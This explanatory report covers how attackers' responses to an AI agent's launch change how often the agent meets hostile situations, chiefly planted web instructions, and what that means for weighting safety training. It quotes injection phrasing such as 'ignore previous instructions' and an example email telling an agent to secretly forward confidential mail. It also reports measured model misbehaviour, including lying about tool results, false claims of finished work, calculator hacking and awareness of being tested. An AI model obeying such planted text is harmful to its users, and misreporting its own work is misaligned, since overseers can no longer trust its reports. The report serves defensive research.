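# How attackers' reactions to an AI agent's release change the misuse frequencies measured before launch

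## Situation frequencies, training weights and how a release can change them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A browser agent, for instance, reads web pages, clicks, types and fills in forms. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes the loop that such agents run. At each step, the model receives the browser's state as page code, a screenshot or both, and outputs a command. Ordinary software executes the command, and the model then receives the new state.

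Before releasing an agent, a developer trains it to handle situations in which it could do serious harm, and must decide how much weight to give each situation in training. That decision depends partly on a forecast of how often the agent will encounter each one. The release can make the forecast wrong, because people who attack, manipulate or misuse agents respond to what a new agent can do. The size and speed of that response, and whether the developer can predict it well enough to train for it, matter for any agent that reads material its developer does not control.

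A hazardous situation is a kind of episode in which the agent could cause serious harm, such as reading a page with hostile instructions or being asked to help with a fraud. Its encounter frequency is the share of the agent's sessions in which it occurs, whether or not the agent acts wrongly.

One such hazard is the planted instruction, which is text that someone puts in a web page, email, document or tool so that an AI agent will read and obey it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because the model reads the user's request and the page's text as one stream of language, with no reliable boundary between instructions and information. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to draft replies to meeting requests. One email contains white text, invisible to the user, telling the agent to forward any message containing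 the word "confidential" to an outside address before it drafts the replies.

Attack success rate is a separate quantity, the share of attack attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% for its Claude Opus 4.5 model in a browser with improved safeguards, against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. This rate doesn't measure how many sessions include an attack. An agent with a 1.4% attack success rate that is attacked in one session out of a hundred will be compromised fourteen times as often as an agent with a 10% rate that is attacked in one session out of ten thousand.

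### Why training oversamples rare dangers

Developers can use reinforcement learning to teach an agent to behave safely. The agent attempts many tasks in simulated settings, a scoring rule rates each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make highly rated behavior more likely. For example, Anthropic plants instructions in simulated web content and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply. The training mix is the proportion of each kind of situation in this training.

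An agent would learn very little about rare dangers from a training mix that copied real use. If planted instructions turn up in 2 of 100,000 sessions, then 100,000 training episodes at the natural rate would contain about two of them, and roughly one such run in seven would contain none. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, illustrate the problem with examples like a failed link in a computer network or a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. At their natural rate, such events happen too seldom for the learner to estimate how much harm they do. Frank and colleagues propose training in a simulator where the rare event is made more common, then correcting for the increase.

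The correction is the importance weight, a situation's expected share in deployment divided by its share in training:

importance weight = expected share in deployment / share in training

The training procedure multiplies each episode's contribution by its weight. Without this weighting, the agent would learn as if hostile pages were as common in real use as in the simulator, and it might bother its user about harmless pages.

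In an invented example, a developer expects planted instructions in 2 of every 100,000 sessions with its agent but gives them 5% of the training mix. Each episode with planted instructions gets an importance weight of 0.00002/0.05 = 0.0004, and each ordinary episode gets 0.99998/0.95, or about 1.05. A run of 100,000 episodes then contains 5,000 with planted instructions, and their combined weight is 5,000 × 0.0004 = 2, which matches the two expected in 100,000 real sessions. The agent learns from 5,000 examples instead of two, but their total influence on its habits stays in proportion to how often the developer expects them in real use.

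Suppose the true rate after launch is 40 in 100,000. The weight should then have been (40/100,000)/0.05 = 0.008, so training gave these cases one-twentieth of the correct weight.

Whether that error matters depends on the stakes. Suppose that asking the user to confirm certain actions reduces usefulness by 1 unit per session on average and reliably stops planted instructions, and that obeying one does 10,000 units of harm. At a rate of 2 in 100,000, the precaution prevents 0.2 units of harm per session, so it isn't worthwhile. At 40 in 100,000 it prevents 4 units, so training with the old weight would steer the agent away from a worthwhile precaution. If the harm were below 2,500 units or above 50,000, the same choice would be right at both rates, and the twentyfold error would not affect this decision.

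Frank and colleagues assume that the learner knows the true rate of rare events and that these events occur independently of the agent's actions. Independence is a reasonable assumption for gusts of wind, which a robot's skills do not affect. But an agent that learns to handle money may well attract more attacks, in which case the rate in the numerator depends partly on the agent. Later theorists write this dependence as a reaction function and look for stable points, at which retraining would change nothing.

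### What makes up an encounter frequency

The encounter frequency for planted instructions is roughly the product of three numbers: how many open items (pages, emails and other content that outsiders can write) the agent reads per session, the share of open items that are hostile, and how likely the agent's search and reading software is to pick up a hostile item relative to an ordinary one. The approximation is good when the product is small, because very few sessions then contain more than one hostile item.

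Public measurements exist mainly for the hostile share. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 web archive and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. The number is both too high and too low for the present purpose. It includes pranks and notices telling crawlers to go away, and it misses any wording outside the list of phrases behind the search, along with everything in private mailboxes. Still, it gives a sense of scale. An agent that reads five open pages per session, and whose search returns hostile pages half as readily as others, would meet one in 5 × 0.000008 × 0.5 = 0.00002 of its sessions, which is the 2 in 100,000 of the invented example. (The five and the half are invented as well.)

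The rate at which an agent retrieves planted text could turn out to be almost anything. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that planted text never surfaced in response to natural queries without special preparation, but an attacker who makes a deliberate effort can get it retrieved. The choice of search engine matters too. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) compared the sources that AI and ordinary search engines return, and found that security vendors had flagged 439 of 125,555 domains as malicious. Flagged domains made up 0.42% of those Bing cited and 0.23% of those Google cited, with most of the AI engines in between. These are general security flags and don't measure planted instructions, but if hostile text follows the same pattern, a developer could nearly halve or double its agent's exposure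 by changing search provider, even if the web itself didn't change.

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, served test pages to the search services of several AI companies and logged every request. No service read text that appears only through JavaScript, and xAI's service read only the first 0.5 MB of a page. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also reuse a page fetched for one user to answer another user's question, and may keep using an old copy for 30 minutes to a day or more. So an instruction planted in a page can reach many sessions through a single fetch, and can keep reaching them for a while after the site's owner deletes it.

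The encounter frequency is the product of the three factors, so it can rise even if attackers change nothing. Chen and colleagues cite a study of ChatGPT in which information seeking grew from 14% to 24% of messages in one year. If agents visited the open web only for such requests and nothing else changed, the encounter frequency would grow by a factor of 24/14, or about 1.7, from 2 to 3.4 in 100,000.

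Growth in total traffic can't be used directly as a multiplier for a training weight. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, recorded a more than 15-fold increase during 2025 in page requests that AI tools made in response to a user's action. This shows that exposure was growing quickly, but part of the growth must have come from more people running more sessions. Extra sessions of the same kind increase the number of encounters, and therefore the harm, but not the encounter frequency. The frequency rises only if each session reads more or if a larger share of sessions involves reading the web.

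Several smaller changes can therefore combine to produce the twentyfold error in the example. If an agent reads twenty-five pages instead of five, the hostile share of the web doubles, and the search tool becomes twice as likely to return hostile pages, the agent encounters 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times as many hostile pages. The largest of these changes, the fivefold increase in pages read, involves no adversary.

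### Who responds to a release

A release can change the agent's value as a target, the effort or money needed to try to misuse it, and the publicity around it. People differ in how these changes affect them and in what they can see.

Deliberate attackers choose a victim, such as the staff of one company or the users of one product, and keep trying for as long as the effort seems worthwhile. They care most about the value of the target. An agent that can read a mailbox and send money offers them far more than a chatbot does, and OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that a browser agent becomes a "higher-value target" as it does more for its user. Google, which published a scan of the web for planted instructions in April 2026, expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication. It reasons that AI systems are now more valuable targets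 and that attackers have begun to automate their work with their own agents, so each attempt takes less effort. Both statements are forecasts by companies that sell the defended product, and neither company measured attackers' motives. A release could also reduce attacks if the new model resists the known methods, because success would be harder and some attackers may give up.

Anyone can open an account, so deliberate attackers can test an attack on their own copy of the agent, see whether it obeys, and revise the attack. They can't see the model's full reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from outside users but gives to its own automated attacker, hoping to find weaknesses before outsiders do.

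People who plant instructions in bulk have no particular victim in mind. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing the security of agents, points out that an attacker who poisons a shared page or document once can affect many agents repeatedly. Much of the planted text on the web also seems to be written once and reused. Khodayari and colleagues traced 95% of their cases to 54 templates, one of which appeared on 1,018 separate hosts. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint took the sharing of templates across domains as a sign of "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation", although neither they nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Google found pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, traps meant to drive agents away, and a small number of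 attempts to steal data or delete files.

A release mainly gives bulk planters more readers. Adding a page still costs them almost nothing, and publicity about a successful attack gives them wording to copy. They probably don't respond much to any single product, though. *AX is the New AEO* (2026), a study of how websites adapt to AI readers, reports that bots made 62.4% of requests for web pages on one major network in September 2026. A site owner therefore has reason to write for machines whichever agent came out last.

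Most of what bulk planters can observe is traffic. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetching software identifies itself to the sites it visits, while xAI's presents itself as an ordinary browser. Wang and colleagues could tell seven browser agents from human visitors, and from one another, by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse, although Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one of the seven. A site owner who makes the effort may therefore be able to notice a new agent even if it does not identify itself. Finding out whether the agent obeyed a planted instruction is harder, unless the instruction makes it do something the site can log, such as opening a second page.

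Opportunistic misusers are ordinary users who misuse a feature because it is new, easy or widely talked about, without having planned to. The hazardous situation here is the abusive request itself, so the encounter frequency is the share of sessions that contain one, and retrieval plays no part. The agent's value as a target hardly matters either. A release can make misuse easier to try, when something that used to take skill now takes a one-sentence request, and its publicity gives people the idea. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) names this as a major concern for forecasting: a release shifts what users type, "especially if users adapt to new model affordances", meaning things the model newly lets them do. Opportunistic misusers see the result at once in their own sessions, and they see what others post. Based on incentives alone, one would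 expect them to react fastest and perhaps lose interest fastest, while planted text stays on its pages until somebody removes it.

### Telling a reaction from drift

A frequency can rise after a launch for reasons unrelated to the launch. Planted instructions might have been spreading anyway, or a new search tool from another company might have turned up more of them. A frequency that changes over time, for any reason, is nonstationary, and past measurements of it do not describe its future values.

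Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, formally distinguish performative drift, a change in incoming data caused by the deployed model's own outputs, from intrinsic drift, which has some other source. Standard drift detectors register that the data have changed but cannot tell which kind of drift occurred. They propose a method based on controlled experiments. For some of the incoming cases, the system replaces the model's outputs with a fixed pattern, reverses the pattern at intervals, and checks whether cases become more common where the pattern currently favours them. On artificial data, the method detected real feedback more often when each trial lasted longer, and it raised a false alarm in 0 to 20% of runs without feedback.

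The nearest equivalent for an agent would be a staggered release, in which randomly chosen users get the agent first and the rest serve as a comparison. This could work well for opportunistic misusers, whose conduct stays within their own accounts, as long as they do not read about the feature and wait for access. It works badly for planted text, because agents in both groups can read the same web page.

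Developers therefore need other evidence for planted text. They can look for wording that names the new product or exploits a feature that only it has, for a series of measurements long enough to show the trend before launch, and for frequencies among comparable agents that did not change. The date the text appeared is especially useful. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older archived copies of their pages and found that 65.8% of those with a copy from twelve months earlier already contained planted instructions at that time. No launch during the following year can have prompted those instructions. The instructions on the remaining third might be a reaction to one or more releases, or ordinary growth. The 32% increase in malicious cases that Google measured between November 2025 and February 2026 could also have any of these causes, because the measurement includes no comparison that would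 tie the rise to any one product.

Simple before-and-after comparisons are weaker still. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often successive ChatGPT models misbehaved in real use. In the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that deployment and the next, though the largest changes were between deployments. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during this period, which makes the variation harder to interpret, and misbehaviour rates depend on the model as well as on the situations it encounters. Even so, anyone who compared one week before a launch with one week after it could easily mistake ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the release.

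### An agent without a history

A developer that has launched models before can compare its old forecasts with what happened and correct the next one. Williams and colleagues forecast by replaying recent conversations through a model that is about to be released. They say the result holds only for traffic like the sample, and they do not offer it as evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances". For very rare failures, they suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the bias, which applies importance weights to measurement. But this also requires old conversations in which the danger appears.

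A wholly new agent is a step-change of this kind. Nobody has records of it opening a mailbox or paying a bill, so the number of open items it will read is a guess. Planters have not yet written anything for it, and its users don't yet know what it will do for them. The developer can borrow a frequency from a chatbot with web search or from a competitor's agent, but that number reflects what the other product reads, its search engine and its notoriety. Because the new agent has no past launches, there is also no record of how far such borrowed numbers tend to be wrong.

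A private trial is of limited help, only partly because of sample size. If the true rate of planted instructions is 2 in 100,000 sessions, a trial of 10,000 sessions has about an 82% chance of containing none. At 40 in 100,000, that chance is only about 2%, so a trial of that size could well expose a twentyfold error, provided the developer notices the instructions that its agent reads. But the trial takes place before most attackers, planters and curious users have heard of the agent. It therefore measures the frequency before they respond, while the developer has to choose a weight for the frequency afterward.

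## Forecasts from past traffic, checked after launch

OpenAI has compared forecasts of this kind with what happened after launch, but for chat models with a long history, not for a new agent. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave in each of twenty ways, then measured how often it did. Developers setting a training mix need to know how often the model meets each situation, not how often it misbehaves. The two frequencies are linked because a model rarely helps with a crime unless somebody asks it to, so the results give some information about how fast users' requests change.

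### Replaying old conversations

The method, which the researchers call deployment simulation, starts with a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details. The researchers delete everything after each sampled message, and the unreleased model writes a new reply. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet, and GPT-5 Thinking grades them for known kinds using a fixed set of instructions. The forecast is the share of replies that fail the grading. After the launch, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model.

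Eleven of the twenty categories are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, like inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. The team reconstructed the forecasts for the earlier launches afterwards. The GPT-5.4 forecast is closer to a real prediction. The team registered its figures on March 6, before the release, but then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20, too late to inform the launch decision. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes could not have shaped the revised forecast.

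### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI reported a median error of 1.5-fold, meaning that half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

Across 60 category-launch pairs, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A correlation this high is easier to reach because the categories differ so much in how common they are. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist material in fewer than 5, and any forecast that gets such differences roughly right will correlate well with the real rates. For the twenty GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

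Predicting the direction of change is harder. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of the 13 disallowed-content rates that changed by at least 1.5-fold. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly, was right for 7 of the 13. Three of its six failures concerned extremism, where the test predicted no change because no model gave an unsafe answer to the difficult prompts. Across all 27 cases, including smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

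The simulation did less well against a forecast that rates would stay the same. The team had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this forecast on average, but the data did not support it (one-sided p = 0.66), although the simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories. The scoring rule measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were true, so common misbehaviours affect the score most. For lying about tools, the simulation was far more accurate than the old rate. It forecast 198 per 100,000, and the real rate was 207, up from 65 under GPT-5.2. For fabricated facts, it forecast 127, but the real rate rose from 268 to 322, and this error lost the simulation slightly more than it had gained on lying about tools.

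The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the 9 where they changed less. Developers can't use this pattern to decide when to rely on the simulation, because they don't know beforehand which rates will change that much.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as though it had run a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

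Forecasts from past traffic can't measure very rare failures, and OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one case on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. In the earlier invented example, planted instructions appear in 2 of every 100,000 sessions, which is only four times that limit. An agent that obeyed 1.4% of them would do so about once in 3.6 million sessions, which is far below the limit.

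### Separating changed inputs from faulty simulation

A forecast can fail because people write different things to the new model, or because the simulated ChatGPT does not work like the real one. To tell these apart, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the launch, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its own deployment. The model and conversations were the same as in the deployment, so any gap between the simulated and real rates comes from the simulation itself, for instance from tools that respond differently. To measure the effect of the conversations alone, they compared GPT-5.4's simulated rate on its own conversations with its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's.

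Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-5.4's failure rate per 100,000 replies is 10 in simulated replies to old conversations, 20 in simulated replies to new ones, and 60 in real replies. The forecast was then too low by a factor of 6, with the change in inputs accounting for a factor of 2 and the faulty simulation for a factor of 3. If the real rate had been 10 per 100,000, the two errors would have cancelled and the forecast would have matched the real rate.

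The simulation was the main source of most of the large errors, including the miss on calculator hacking. If the simulation had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and says it has since fixed this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median simulation error of 1.2-fold for a later version. OpenAI measured this by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations through GPT-5.5, so the figure leaves out any change in what users write. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

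The 2.5-fold figure comes closest in this work to measuring how inputs change around a launch. For disallowed content, it behaves somewhat like an encounter frequency. If twice as many people ask a given model for help with violent crime, and their requests are no harder to refuse than before, the model's failures in that category will double. But requests that the model always refuses don't raise the failure rate, so a surge of crude attempts could go unnoticed.

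The figure also combines the effects of several causes. The GPT-5.2 conversations run from December 11 to January 31 and the GPT-5.4 ones from March 12 to March 26, so at least 40 days of ordinary change separate them. The conversations also contain earlier replies from whichever model was then in use, and these influence what users write next. The launch may have contributed less than the total, or more if other changes offset part of its effect.

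Rates often varied more within one deployment than between deployments, so the researchers suggest that sampling only the latest traffic might have worked better than sampling from several weeks or months, as they did. This would reduce the error from gradual change, but the sample would not include conversations that people start having because of the launch.

### Conversations from 2023

Using conversations that are years out of date is a harsher test of how much the inputs matter. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024 from users who agreed to publication. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in private traffic.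 They wanted to know whether outsiders, who cannot see that traffic, could still make useful forecasts.

Forecasts from WildChat matched real rates fairly well. Their correlation with the real rates was 0.65, and 95% of them fell within a factor of about 11. In the main paper, which covers three of the models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. The typical error was therefore only about 40% larger with WildChat, even though its conversations were two to three years old and came from a different group of people. Ordinary chat seems to change slowly in the ways that matter for these categories.

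One reason may be that many of the failures depend more on the model than on the request. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking on WildChat conversations about as often as in real use, although the conversations predate the behavior. A failure like that will appear in almost any large sample of chats, even an old one. But an agent can only obey planted instructions if the sample contains them.

Forecasts were much worse for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Raw errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few extreme cases probably explain that ratio, since the same post reports an average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. Still, Sheahan and Carroll found that forecasts were worst where current use differed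 most from the old chats, and use has changed most in work with tools.

### Replaying an agent's work

OpenAI has also simulated deployments of coding agents, using its own employees' past tasks. Replaying an agent's actions on live systems could cause the harm being studied, so another language model simulates the tools' responses. This model has access to the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of past tool responses. To test how realistic the simulations were, Williams and colleagues took a sample from about 120,000 tasks and showed a judge model a real run and a simulated one. When the simulator had all these resources, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. Without them, the rate was 11.6%.

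OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a figure of 42.6% across 54,218 such tasks. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, though several different models had produced that traffic. Usage changed even among this sheltered population of users. OpenAI found more reasoning about grading and oversight in the replayed tasks than it had for GPT-5.6, whose system card came out eight weeks earlier, and took this as a sign of "a distribution shift in the conversations".

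Replay can give a coding agent realistic surroundings without exposing it to attacks. The simulator draws on files and responses from earlier work, so a planted instruction appears only if an earlier agent encountered it or the simulator invents one. Any new text that attackers write for the new agent will be missing from the replay.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Estimating how often failures occur below the floor of 1 in 200,000 requires extrapolation. A model that refuses a request almost every time may still comply once in ten thousand attempts. For each test query, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the elicitation probability *p*, the chance that one reply shows the unwanted behaviour. It then forecasts the highest *p* among many more queries than were tested.

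They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other record events, implies that for many distributions the share *S* of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line at the high end:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, with *a* negative

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in *n* should then score above −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. They convert that score back into a probability, which is their forecast for the worst of *n* queries.

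Each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the worst query's success probability by the same fraction. Suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds once in a million tries (10⁻⁶) and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in ten thousand (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, so it should shrink by a third again at 10,000 queries, to about −2.67 (1 in 460), and once more at 100,000, to about −1.78 (1 in 60). A small test can therefore miss queries that succeed often enough to be a practical method of attack.

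Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all test sizes, forecasts of the worst query were that close 72% of the time. The rest could be very far off, since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. Underestimates are the more dangerous error in a safety forecast. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler approach that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

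These forecasts depend on new queries coming from the same source as the test queries. In the misuse experiment they did, because a language model wrote 100,000 queries per substance from a fixed prompt and the researchers split them into a small "evaluation" set and a large "deployment" set. They describe the adversaries as "non-adaptive" and acknowledge that real ones may adjust their queries to the model. If an attacker finds a phrasing that works and posts it, the most dangerous queries are no longer as rare as one in 100,000, and a line fitted to earlier scores no longer describes them.

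The developer also has to supply the number of dangerous queries. If a launch triples the number of people asking how to make a poison, the formula can turn the larger *n* into a risk, but it can't predict the tripling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. Its method builds an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful replies more readily, and reweights its output to estimate how often the normal model would produce them. The reweighting is the same kind of correction as an importance weight. This gives the chance of a harmful reply to a given query, but not how often people will send that query.

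### Why successive chat models are an easy case

These results are evidence against one version of the drift claim, that any release quickly makes past traffic useless. Across twenty categories and a gap of weeks to months, changed inputs caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold. An error of that size would not change the decision in the earlier example, where a precaution cost five times as much as the harm it prevented.

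But these launches gave adversaries little to react to. Each model replaced a similar one in ChatGPT, whose users already knew what the product was for. None of the launches gave the assistant its first access to a mailbox or a bank account, so its value as a target and the effort needed to misuse it probably changed little. Williams and colleagues warn that new applications, tools and connections to other services can make old conversations unrepresentative, as can world events and the time of year.

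The sample also leaves out many kinds of traffic in which attackers would be likely to appear. The main study excludes traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and from the API, the interface outside programs use to reach the models. It also excludes business accounts, temporary chats, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. Someone looking for ways to break a model has obvious reasons to prefer a temporary chat or the API. The study also omits conversations with attached files, and an attached document is one of the simplest ways for a planted instruction to reach a chatbot.

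The measurement of GPT-5.4 may also have missed some reactions because it ran only from 7 to 21 days after release. If opportunistic misusers react within days and then lose interest, as some have after the launch of a new feature, much of their activity would have come before the measurement began. Planters, who have to write and publish text and wait for an agent to find it, might hardly have started by the end of the measurement period.

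The study therefore provides little evidence about planted instructions, because none of its categories covers obeying one and it does not count attempts. The 2.5-fold figure is a reasonable allowance for ordinary change between similar chat models, but it comes from the wrong population for estimating a new agent's exposure to attack. Measuring that exposure directly would be simpler than the simulation in some ways. A developer could run one fixed detector for hostile text over everything its agents read in the weeks before a launch and the weeks after it, counting from the first day, and compare the share of sessions in which the detector finds something.

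## Scans of the web for instructions aimed at AI agents

Developers have their agents' session records, so they can compare what the agents read before and after a launch. Outsiders have to work from archives of the public web, where they can count planted instructions but can't see whether any agent reads them. These counts roughly show how common such text is and how quickly it accumulates. They are more informative about people who plant text in bulk than about attackers who target a particular victim.

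### Eight pages per million

In a scan published in April 2026, Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 archive from Common Crawl, an organization that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. They collected phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" from research papers and published attacks, then substituted synonyms to expand the list to 3,963 phrases. They found 27,860 matches across 1.2 billion addresses. More than half were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles that quote the phrases to explain them. Two reviewers grouped matches with similar wording and surroundings, checked the unresolved ones individually, and identified 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million addresses.

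They made an exception for HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. They accepted every match in a header as genuine, because such a phrase has no ordinary use there. The rule is sensible, but it means that no reviewer judged 5,408 of the 12,075 instructions.

The affected pages belong to only 285 of 24.8 million hosts (named servers, such as blog.example.org), an average of 34 pages per affected host. A few people's decisions can therefore change the page count considerably. One instruction, to write a story about some topic, appeared on 1,463 pages of just two hosts. If the owners of those hosts deleted it, the total could fall by as much as 15%.

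Site operators placed 80.6% of the instructions on their own sites. People posting on someone else's platform, such as in job advertisements, placed 17.6%, and commenters and forum users placed 1.8%. An attacker who wants to reach the readers of a popular site usually has to post there as a contributor or commenter, so the two smaller shares matter more to a developer than their size suggests.

To study what the instructions were for, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue internet-connected machines. Most of the 15,387 instructions in the combined collection follow the 54 templates mentioned earlier. Some have several aims, so the categories overlap:

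- 8,469 tell the model to produce garbage, such as random numbers or the word "cabbage" five million times.
- 4,093 forbid the reuse of personal information or copyrighted work.
- 3,096 try to expose bots, for instance by telling automated job applicants to start with the phrase "I AM A BOT".
- 1,521 promote a product, a website or a job candidate.
- 157 contain harmful commands, such as one to delete a database.
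- 13 try to extract secrets or the model's hidden instructions.

The researchers classify the garbage requests as offensive, but many look like protests. In one example, a request for random numbers comes just before a notice that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their intellectual property. Attempts to steal data or run harmful commands make up about 1% of the collection.

### How long the instructions had been there

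Khodayari and colleagues also looked up older copies of the 9,676 pages in the Internet Archive and searched them for the same phrases.

| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Copies that already held an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 8,600 (93.1%) |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 6,877 (77.3%) |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 5,672 (65.8%) |

Most of the text was therefore at least a year old. The researchers started from pages that held an instruction in October 2025, so they didn't count pages that had held one earlier and dropped it. Because of this omission, the figures don't show that the total grew by about half in that year, from 65.8 to 100.

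The effect of this omission is easy to work out. Call the number of affected pages now *N*, and let *s* be the share of them that were already affected a year ago. Let *r* be the share of last year's affected pages that still are. The survivors number *sN*, so last year's total was *sN*/*r*, and the total has changed by a factor of

growth = *N* / (*sN*/*r*) = *r*/*s*

The look back gives *s* = 0.658 but not *r*. If every page had kept its instruction, the total would have grown by a factor of 1/0.658, or 1.52. If 65.8% had kept it, the total would have stayed the same, and if half had, it would have fallen by 24%.

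Because *r* can't exceed 1, the look back shows that the increase over the year was at most 52% for pages and wording that the scan could detect. If all 1,056 pages without an archived copy from October 2024 were new, *s* would fall to 5,672/9,676 and the maximum increase would rise to 71%.

There is some evidence about *r* for instructions in the page body. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues loaded the pages that had contained these instructions and found that 1,583 of 4,608 (34%) were gone. Some had been in job listings that had since closed or forms that had changed. The team reopened the pages in an ordinary browser window to check that the sites were not just hiding the text from automated visitors.

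Page-body text thus has an *r* of about 0.66 over roughly three months. The three-month *s* of 0.931 describes different text, so dividing 0.66 by it does not establish that the total was shrinking by 30% a quarter. A header can stay in a server's settings for years, long after a job advertisement would have been removed because the job was filled. If everything outside the page body had stayed, the loss across the whole collection would have been 1,583 of 15,387, or 10%, and *r*/*s* would be 0.90/0.93, or about 0.96. This calculation is crude because it mixes two quarters and compares instructions with pages, but it shows that the data are consistent with a nearly constant total in which new text replaces old.

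### Google's 32% increase

Google ran the same scan on several monthly versions of Common Crawl, which is a better way to measure growth. Its analysts searched for well-known phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. The 32% increase in malicious cases mentioned earlier covers the three months from November 2025 to February 2026. If that rate continued, the number of malicious cases would triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0).

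Google did not publish the number of cases behind the percentage. A 32% rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300, and only the larger rise would be clearly distinguishable from chance. The malicious category consists of attempts to steal data or destroy files, and Google says it saw only a small number of attempts to steal data. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, the nearest equivalents appear on at most 34 hosts. A 32% rise from 34 would add about 11 hosts, which could easily be random variation. Google scanned whole archives and probably found more cases than this, but nobody outside the company can check. The archives also vary in size by up to half, and Google did not say whether it corrected for that.

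Most of the instructions the analysts found were crude, and few site owners had copied the data-theft prompts that security researchers published in 2025. Anyone could have copied those prompts, so widespread use on public pages probably lags publication by at least several months.

Google attributes the delay to two obstacles. Planting instructions used to be difficult, and an AI system that obeyed them often failed to carry out the harmful action, so attackers had little to gain. Google's forecast of more attacks depends on both obstacles shrinking. If this explanation is right, attackers are responding to what agents in general can do, which changes over many releases. A single new product would matter only if it made attacks noticeably easier or more rewarding, for instance by giving millions of people an agent that can make payments.

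### Fraud attempts reported by security companies

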